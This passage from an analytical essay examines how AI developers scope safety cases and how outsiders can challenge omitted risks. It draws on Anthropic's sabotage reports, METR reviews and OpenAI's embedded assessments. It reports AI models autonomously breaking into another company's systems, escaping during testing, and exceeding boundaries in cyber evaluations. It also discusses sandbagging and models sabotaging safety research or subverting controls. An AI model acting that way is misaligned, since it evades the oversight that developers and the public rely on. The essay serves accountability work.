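| From overall risk to domains | The list includes every major domain, and the acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
| From cyber risk to types of attack | Every attack is either conventional or novel | True by definition |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The chosen risk models are the ones that matter | Outside experts' work or validation |
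| From proxy tasks to real ability | Only the choice of tasks and the scoring thresholds affect whether the tasks are adequate | None |
| From proxy tasks to test set-ups | The set-ups adequately address the risk model | Expert input |
| From test scores to the model's best performance | Poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score could be too low | None |

The split into conventional and novel attacks covers every attack only because "novel" includes everything the developer hasn't thought of. Since nobody can test for such attacks in advance, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues accept that harm could spread faster than the developer can react, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

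The choice of risk models is less well supported. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a hard one. But AI models have uneven skills, and one that is poor at finding software flaws might still write excellent phishing emails. The template also measures help by whether an attacker rises to a higher level of skill, so it would miss the help given to an expert who used the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and leave it to further research.

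In 2024, Goemans and colleagues also set aside for further research any attacks that AI systems carry out on their own, and called such abilities speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems with no human directing them. None of the template's conventional risk models would have covered this, because each begins with a human attacker. The breach might have counted as a novel attack or as loss of control, but Goemans and colleagues designed the template for decisions about releasing a model, and OpenAI's models escaped during testing. Both limits were reasonable when the template was written, but a safety case that kept to them would have missed the incident.

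Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach a probability to each claim. Five of the completeness claims in the table aren't true by definition. If a developer were 95% sure of each, and its errors were independent, all five would hold with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The other 23% is the chance that the argument leaves something out, which may be harmless. But a developer with that much doubt about its argument can't use it to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million.

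### The arithmetic of an omitted pathway

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a developer will release a model only if the yearly chance that it causes a catastrophe is below 1%. The developer assesses three pathways and shows that their chances are at most 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so:

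total risk ≤ 0.1% + 0.2% + 0.1% + omitted risk = 0.4% + omitted risk

The case therefore holds only if the omitted pathways add less than 0.6%. This is the largest allowance, yet the developer has probably spent nearly all its effort on bounding the three pathways it assessed. Testing those three further helps only a little. If the developer halved all three bounds, the omitted pathways could add up to 0.8% instead of 0.6%. If they actually added 1.2%, the total would exceed the limit even with perfect safeguards on the assessed pathways.

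An author who controls the scope can also make a failing case appear to pass. Suppose the developer assesses a fourth pathway and can't get its bound below 0.7%. The assessed total is then at least 1.1%, so the case fails. If the developer drops that pathway from the scope, the assessed total falls back to 0.4%, although the model is as dangerous as before.

Each bound in the sum also has to allow for the possibility that another pathway has already occurred. For example, a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research could make a later weapons test unreliable, and a bound based on that test would then be too low. If a developer sets a separate 1% limit for each domain, three domains at 0.9% each would all pass, though the total risk could be as high as 2.7%. In their cyber case, Goemans and colleagues assume that individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total, and leave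 checking this to the top level of the full safety case.

The developer in this example can soundly claim that the three assessed pathways add at most 0.4%, whatever it has left out, but the same evidence doesn't show that the model's total risk is below 1%. So an author can set the scope and still write a sound case, provided the conclusion is no broader than the scope. However, whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know its total risk.

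### What can limit the omitted part

A reference list reminds developers of risks that others have already identified. Engineers also use systematic methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part of a system could fail. Both methods can lead developers to list a risk they would otherwise have left out without comment, but neither provides a probability for the risks still missing.

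A list of harms can also miss the places where those harms could occur. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later admitted that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An inventory of every place where people could use the models would have been more useful here than another list of dangers.

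Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing to find risks that the literature has missed. It can also give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 20 pathways, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's pathways, which suggests that it found about 60% of all pathways. The total would then be about 25. The teams found 23 between them, so about two would be missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But two teams that have read the same papers will tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't measure risk, and the two missing pathways could carry almost none of it or most of it.

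A developer can get the missing number by asking experts how likely a catastrophe is from pathways it hasn't listed, but their answers may be unreliable. In a report on its own models, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its understanding of even the pathways it had described was too limited for its staff to agree on a precise probability. If experts' answers about unlisted pathways ranged from 0.01% to 5%, the developer couldn't show that the probability was below 0.6%.

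Incident records provide firmer evidence but accumulate slowly. To be about 95% confident that omitted pathways add less than 0.6% a year to the risk of catastrophe, a developer would need roughly 500 combined years of model use without a catastrophe from any of them. Twenty models in use for four years each would provide only 80, and most of those years would come from older, weaker models.

Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because they are more common. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic used a model to search the contractors' conversations for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought, and raised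 its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It changed the rating because the original assessment had left something out, not because it had found a new attack or a new ability in its models.

The remaining option is a safety margin. A developer might require the assessed pathways to stay below 0.4%, leaving 0.6% for everything else, or set its capability thresholds low enough that an unexpected improvement after release wouldn't make the model dangerous. A margin can protect against risks that nobody has thought of, but the developer still has to decide how large it should be. AI developers mostly have to guess, because they don't have anything like the long record of failed bridges that bridge builders can use.

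None of these methods can establish a figure such as 0.6% today. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable risk", because they think a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that current evaluations can't provide. But a qualitative standard makes it harder to tell how much a developer has allowed for the risks it omitted.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic's reports on its own models are a good test of whether a developer's conclusions match its scope. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced the first one in October 2025. That report assessed Claude Opus 4 for sabotage risk, which Anthropic defined as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assessed the same risk in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's general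 *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also includes sabotage as a threat model.

The next general report came out on 14 August 2026. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the report's three subjects as misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Apart from its entry on cyberattacks, the table covers only the part on misalignment.

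| Report | Outside the scope | Reason | Does the conclusion match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, October 2025 | Harm in which people's intentions are central; flattery of users; code that cheats on tests; later models that differ too much | Anthropic's policy had so far dealt mainly with misuse; flattery doesn't contribute to the chosen pathways; small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour | Yes in the final section, but the introduction is broader |
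| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Harm in which people's intentions are central; later models that differ too much | Small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour | Yes on misuse, but not on innocent mistakes |
| August 2026 | Honest mistakes; cyberattacks as a threat model of their own; risks from future models | Mistakes don't fit the definition of misalignment; Mowshowitz takes the reason on cyberattacks to be that they aren't catastrophic enough alone | Yes, because the rating is specifically for misalignment |

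In the introduction to its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded human misuse, such as a terrorist using the model. It carefully worded its main conclusions to match, finding a "very low but not negligible" risk of catastrophes that the model's misaligned actions substantially enable. But later in the introduction, it gave the same rating to the contribution to catastrophic risk "posed by the deployment of Claude Opus 4", which seems to include such misuse.

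The 2026 report on Opus 4.6 describes a threat that includes models making "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but its conclusion covers only misaligned actions. A model that accidentally ruined an important safety experiment would fit the description but fall outside the conclusion. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes from the threat model too, which made the report more consistent by narrowing its scope.

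Mowshowitz thinks this was the wrong correction. He argues that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental, and that models pursuing a task carelessly can corrupt research as badly as models that intend to. The main reassurance in Anthropic's reports is that its models probably have no stable dangerous goals. That offers little reassurance about harm from a model without such goals.

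Anthropic also lists events that would make its argument no longer valid. In 2025 these included a jump in reasoning ability worth at least three months of progress at the time, and a model being used in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Under these conditions, the Opus 4 report also covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already public. The February 2026 general report likewise covered models only up to Opus 4.6, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes, so the general report's conclusions didn't apply to the stronger Mythos Preview.

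Some of Anthropic's later edits narrowed its claims. In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it saw an achievable path to significant improvement. A changelog entry from 10 April limits that claim to failures like those Anthropic had already identified. The change is small, but a developer should limit its claims this way when its evidence covers only the problems it has found.

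### Can a few pathways represent the rest?

In 2025 Anthropic analysed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting security flaws for later models to use, or influencing government decisions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the list is complete. It called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. It reasoned that the same barriers would stop similar pathways that aren't on the list. For instance, a model that struggles to hide its reasoning would probably be detected whichever pathway it attempted.

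This answers the completeness problem better than a longer list would, because it gives a reason to think the omitted risk is small. But it works only for pathways that run into those barriers. Anthropic's filters were useless on the human feedback platforms, for example, because they weren't running there, although that case involved misuse and not sabotage.

Anthropic has had trouble stating precisely how much its list of pathways covers. In 2025 it said that it wouldn't argue that the list was sufficient and would make a "narrower claim", that its evidence largely dealt with any sabotage pathway posing severe risks. That isn't really narrower, since "any" includes the pathways nobody has thought of. In the Opus 4.6 report, it claimed that the listed pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". This allows for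 the possibility that some risk may be left over, but it still requires evidence that dissimilar pathways are rare, which nobody can easily provide. Mowshowitz reports that the August version includes the unqualified claim "Threat modeling is sufficient".

He rejects that claim. He argues that if a developer lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with them, this is little evidence about an unexpected ninth, because the developer designed its defences with the eight in mind. The eight would be representative only if they worked like a "held out test set", examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so that they can test it fairly afterwards. Anthropic could try something similar by asking people who hadn't seen its safeguards to write new pathways, then checking how many the existing safeguards would stop. If they stopped 19 out of 20, the claim would be much easier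 to believe.

The list has also become shorter. Anthropic's 2025 list had nine pathways, including a model leaking the company's confidential information, which Anthropic called the least well mitigated and the most likely to cause a significant incident. The 2026 report on Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways and omits leaks. Anthropic had said in 2025 that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways, which may explain the change. But a reader who saw only the newer list wouldn't know that the pathway Anthropic had considered least well mitigated was gone.

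In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. In the earlier sum, Anthropic left its estimates for the assessed pathways roughly unchanged and increased its allowance for what it might have missed. This was a sensible response to learning that models behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

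However, summaries may leave out a report's careful wording. Axios summarised the report as finding that the risks of the most serious harms from Anthropic's models were still low. Anthropic had rated only three kinds of harm, and a major cyberattack by human criminals was not one of them. A developer can't control how journalists summarise its work, but it could put the exclusions in the same sentence as the rating.

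### A narrow case or the whole system

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York argue that a safety case for a model alone leaves out too much. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness. An integrated case considers social and ethical questions alongside technical evidence, and a grounded case uses established methods from safety engineering.

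Habli and colleagues' structure starts with an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears the risk. Below that is a safety argument for each system in the place where people will use it, and at the lowest level are arguments about the AI models inside those systems. Habli and colleagues object that most work on frontier AI covers only this lowest level, testing whether a model has a dangerous ability and largely ignoring the more immediate harm that can follow when someone builds the model into a product.

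One of their examples comes from intensive care. Hospital rules say that a nurse should have a written prescription before giving certain drugs, but in an emergency the doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that insisted on the prescription could delay urgent treatment without making an error. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this, because the danger comes from how the ward really works.

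The York approach is also stricter about completeness. Habli and colleagues want developers to show that a system stays safe both within and outside its intended conditions. They attach a separate argument to the list of hazards, explaining how the developers compiled, reviewed and updated it. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, assume two of their completeness claims without evidence.

The argument for a narrow scope is mainly practical. Habli and colleagues themselves accept that a narrow scope allows stronger and more detailed evidence. A reviewer can check whether a model solved a set of hacking tasks much more easily than whether its benefits to society are fairly distributed. Even narrow safety cases take a lot of work. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the report on Opus 4 took six months and drew on information from hundreds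 of people. A safety case covering every use of the model might not be ready until the company had replaced the model.

A narrow safety case also depends on someone else having made the wider judgement. Goemans and colleagues leave out benefits because they presume an outside party has already weighed them and decided how much risk is acceptable. For most frontier models, no outside party has done so, and the developer makes that judgement as well as setting the scope of the case.

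The two approaches can be combined. Habli and colleagues include a place for arguments about general-purpose models, and a cyber case like the one Goemans and colleagues describe would fit there. When a hospital buys a system built on a frontier model, the hospital and its supplier can write the safety argument for the ward, since they know how the staff work and the developer doesn't. The developer's case would be one part of that argument.

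This division of labour breaks down when the developer runs the product. If a company offers its own chatbot to the public, no hospital or supplier stands between the model and the patient who asks about a drug dose. A safety case limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could contain only sound arguments and still omit the 400 deaths a year from faulty advice in the earlier example. Only the developer can write the missing argument, because it designed the product and can see how people use it.

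## How outsiders can find and challenge an omission

People outside the company can notice that a safety case leaves out a risk and ask about it, though only the developer can write the missing part. This is easier when the developer has published its reasons for leaving risks out, but most developers have published very little.

### How well developers explain their exclusions

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took the criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which requires developers to justify every exclusion. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with 10% meaning that the company barely acknowledges the point. Phrases such as "we may consider" received lower scores than firm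 promises. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. On identifying risks, one of the four parts of the assessment, the median was 16% and the best score was OpenAI's 32%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47% on identifying risks, nearly triple the median.

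One criterion covers how well a developer documents its reasons for excluding risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta had both published criteria for including a risk, but neither explained why the excluded risks did not meet those criteria. Cohere said it rejected nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because studies of them lacked mature methods and clear threat models. It still scored no more than 10%, which seems harsh, since critics can at least respond to its reason.

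Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They scored only documents, so a company with careful staff but a short framework scores badly. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, and two reasonable people could score the same passage differently. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The scores for coverage of known risks show how this can mislead. OpenAI got 63% and Google DeepMind 43%, although only Google DeepMind covered all four suggested risk areas. OpenAI stood out for splitting autonomy into what Stelling and colleagues call "tracked subcategories", but these are actually its Research Categories.

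Other ratings order the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch and the Index both count things outside the frameworks, such as published safety research. The SaferAI study's scores are for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, although a later revision of the study mentions the February 2026 version. For someone investigating an omission, the published reasoning behind each score is more useful than the ranking, because it includes the relevant passage of the framework and a suggested improvement.

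### Comparing versions of a framework

Anyone can compare two versions of a public document and choose what to look for. xAI and Google DeepMind both changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside testers would examine its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. In September, Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework. It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models as justification for a release.

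There may have been good reasons for these changes, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Companies can explain such changes. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published long arguments for doing so.

A comparison can also show that a company has stopped looking for new risks. OpenAI's 2023 framework described a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of risk the company had not yet thought of. By 2025, no company's framework scored more than 10% for a commitment to identify unknown risks, and eight of the twelve scored zero. Losing that workstream may matter more than removing any single risk, because the workstream was meant to find risks missing from the list.

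Comparing versions can't reveal a risk that was never on the list. When it does reveal a change, the company doesn't have to explain it unless a law such as California's requires a reason for material changes.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Reviewers who can see confidential material can ask better questions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, and Anthropic said the exchange sped up some changes in its practices.

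METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's general report of February 2026, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes they had discussed.

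In November 2026, METR disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work caused concern in the field, and some people called for new regulation.

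These reviews can change Anthropic's argument and embarrass the company, but Anthropic chooses what the argument covers, and METR mostly examines a case the company has already written. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes reviews of the August 2026 report's sections on misalignment and automated research. Someone reviewing those sections has no particular reason to ask why the report has no section on cyberattacks.

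The terms of outside review have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, though it did neither. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

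Other companies have had looser terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving four companies, let any of them withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot for robust accountability. In the SaferAI study, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

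### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Embedded assessors work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised something similar in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

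OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use as the pilot's subject, so the pilot won't examine whether OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion or nuclear weapons. Some assessors have a fair amount of freedom within that subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities as it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests may have missed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

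Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the assignment closest to a search for omissions. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They could report that an important test is missing.

The rules on disputes and publication will largely determine what outsiders learn:

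- **Access:** Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- **Disputes:** Disagreements go to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.
- **Redactions:** OpenAI sees the report first and can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
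- **Unreleased models:** Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will get the full findings.
- **Conversations with staff:** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The published list of refusals could be especially useful to critics, because each refusal identifies something that no outsider has checked. The rule on unreleased models is harder to defend. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, so a similar finding might reach only the board committee.

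Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that assessors need those conversations to find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI invited credible critics voluntarily.

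It is too early to say what the pilot has changed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a six-week visit provides. Even GovAI's suggested starting areas (monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment) concern how a company handles its own models, not which harms to the public it should test for.

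### Testing released models and complaining to auditors

Researchers who test a released model can choose which risks to study. The British persuasion experiment, for example, produced some of the best evidence on a risk that OpenAI had dropped. But OpenAI has not put persuasion back on its list of risks, and nothing obliges it to respond to the evidence.

Outside researchers usually see only what a customer sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a customer can't test, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model.

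Government testers come closer to finding and challenging an omission. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits work by the US and UK government institutes with "concrete improvements" in its systems. That work covered frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, so it seems to have improved OpenAI's handling of risks it already tracked.

A complaint to a certification body is a slower route. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that audit management systems, requires them to accept complaints about the companies they certify and to have someone not previously involved approve the decision. The complainant can't see the company's files, and the complaint must fall within the scope of the certificate. An outsider could report that a developer had wrongly excluded a security control from its Statement of Applicability, but a complaint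 that the developer never tests for nuclear risks would probably fail, because no ISO certificate requires that test.

### Using defeaters to challenge a missing branch

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. It can attack a claim directly ("the model did help a novice"), the evidence ("the model held back during the test"), or the inference from the evidence to the claim ("passing these tests doesn't make the model safe, because they cover only three dangers"). An outsider challenging an omitted risk needs to attack the inference, since every claim in the case may be true.

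Suppose a developer argues that its model poses no unacceptable risk because it is safe with respect to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A useful defeater describes a pathway that none of these three branches covers and explains how it could lead to unacceptable harm. A reviewer who only writes "you may have forgotten something" gives the developer nothing to answer. The reviewer attaches the defeater to the step where the developer divides the overall risk into three, because that is where the developer claims the list is complete.

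The developer can reply by adding a branch with its own evidence, or by showing that an existing branch already covers the pathway or that the pathway adds too little risk to matter. Until it does one of these, the defeater stays open and the conclusion doesn't hold. In the earlier example, the assessed pathways added up to 0.4% and the limit was 1%, so the reviewer only has to show that the omitted pathway could plausibly add another 0.6%.

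The developer can also narrow its conclusion so that it no longer covers the omitted pathway. This is honest, and Anthropic did something similar when it excluded innocent mistakes and gave a rating only for misalignment. The reviewer should then raise the same objection to the decision to release the model, because that decision still depends on the total risk.

Reviewers can start with developers' risk reports. Anthropic's August 2026 report has about two pages on the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" and a separate section on considerations outside the scope of its misalignment assessment. A reviewer could check whether each item in that section is dealt with elsewhere in the report.

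### A worked challenge: large-scale fraud

A developer might use OpenAI's five criteria and test for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not mention fraud in its framework. A consumer group might believe that criminals could use the developer's AI agents to run scams on a scale no human gang could manage.

The group starts by reading all the developer's policies, not just its safety framework. The usage policy bans fraud, so the developer has reassigned that risk from the framework to the usage policy. But the usage policy sets no threshold for the model's abilities and gives nobody the power to delay a release.

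Next, the group writes a threat model in which a gang gives the agents a list of phone numbers, and the agents befriend people over several weeks and persuade them to transfer their savings. With invented numbers, 100 million conversations at 50 cents each cost the gang $50 million. If 1% of the targets lose $5,000 each, the gang takes $5 billion. Forty such gangs would take $200 billion.

The group then compares the threat model with each criterion and writes down the objection it expects.

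| Criterion | The group's argument | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Human scammers already use every step | Banks would block many of the payments |
| Measurable | Testers can count how often an agent talks volunteers out of play money | Play money may not predict real losses |
| Severe | Forty gangs would take $200 billion | One gang would take only $5 billion |
| Net new | No small gang could hold 100 million long conversations in 2021 | Large scam operations already existed |
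| Instantaneous or irremediable | Gangs launder the money abroad and victims rarely recover it | The developer can close the gangs' accounts |

Severity is the weakest point. The group can argue that OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single culprit or a single incident, but the developer could reasonably answer that forty separate gangs are forty separate harms. That answer would still help the group, because the exclusion would then rest on an explicit claim that no single operation could cause losses on that scale, which later evidence could disprove.

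Now the group looks for a peer or a law that includes the risk. METR's survey of twelve frameworks is a convenient place to start, but it is a year old and doesn't show Meta's entry on large-scale fraud. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but only if the losses from one incident exceed $1 billion. Neither Meta's entry nor California's definition proves that fraud belongs on this developer's list. But Meta's entry makes it hard to argue that no framework could include fraud, and Stelling and colleagues give the same reason for comparing companies.

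Finally, the group asks the developer to record a decision, without insisting that it start testing at once. A good reply might look like this:

| Field | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Study fraud, but don't yet test for it before every release |
| Reason | Total losses could be severe, but no existing test predicts them well |
| Owner | The head of fraud investigations |
| What would change the decision | A usable test, or confirmed losses above $1 billion from scams using the company's models |
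| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

The group hasn't got everything it wanted, but it now has a person to contact and a date to ask again. If the developer ignores the request, the group can publish the file, or send it to an outside reviewer or to a regulator that can demand an answer. Any of them will find the file much harder to dismiss if it already contains the best objections.

### Why developers limit outside challenge

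Developers have good security reasons to restrict access. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. The same month, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. GovAI proposes bringing evaluators inside, where the developer's own security controls apply. Outsiders can also request a written reason, as the consumer group did, without access to a model.

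Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It gives this information to evaluators and asks them to publish their reasoning. This works if the evaluators can say when a redaction matters, but a company should be able to explain why it doesn't test for fraud without revealing anything confidential.

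Developers also want time to respond to findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense when an evaluation leaves out a category of risk, because attackers learn little from hearing that a company doesn't assess it.

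The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation". A developer knows when its model is ready to test, but that protection is weaker if the developer also chooses what the assessors test.

Perhaps the best objection is that outsiders can think up speculative risks faster than anyone can answer them. A developer can deal with this by requiring each submission to include a threat model and an argument on each criterion, as in the fraud example. Handling 200 such submissions a year at two hours each would take 400 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. By comparison, Apollo's pilot alone will take 24 months of staff time. Campaigners could use AI to send thousands of submissions, but the developer could group the duplicates and publish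 one answer to each group.

### Who has to prove what

Much depends on what happens when neither side can prove its point. That varies a lot between the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who bears the burden of proof | Result if they can't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own criteria | Whoever wants to add the risk | The risk stays off the list |
| Comparing versions | The critic, who must show that a commitment became weaker | The new wording stands |
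| Review of a risk report | The developer for the claims it makes, the reviewer for anything it left out | The report stands, with any doubts on record |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | The assessor, partly with evidence that OpenAI must confirm | The finding may stay unpublished |
| Tests of released models | The researcher | The model stays on sale |
| Complaint to a certification body | The complainant first, then the company | The certificate stays valid |
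| Safety case open to defeaters | The developer, once a reviewer has raised a specific doubt | The conclusion doesn't hold |
| The rule proposed by Campos and colleagues | The developer, who must show that scientists consider the risk negligible or unlikely to apply | The risk stays on the list |

Most current arrangements put the burden on the outsider, who has the least information. The consumer group can describe how a scam would work, but only the developer can test its unreleased agents or count the scams its investigators have found. Putting the whole burden on the developer also has a drawback, because it would have to disprove every idea anyone sent in. The defeater method divides the work more sensibly. The critic has to describe a specific pathway to severe harm, which doesn't require inside information, and the developer then has to answer with the evidence that only it has.
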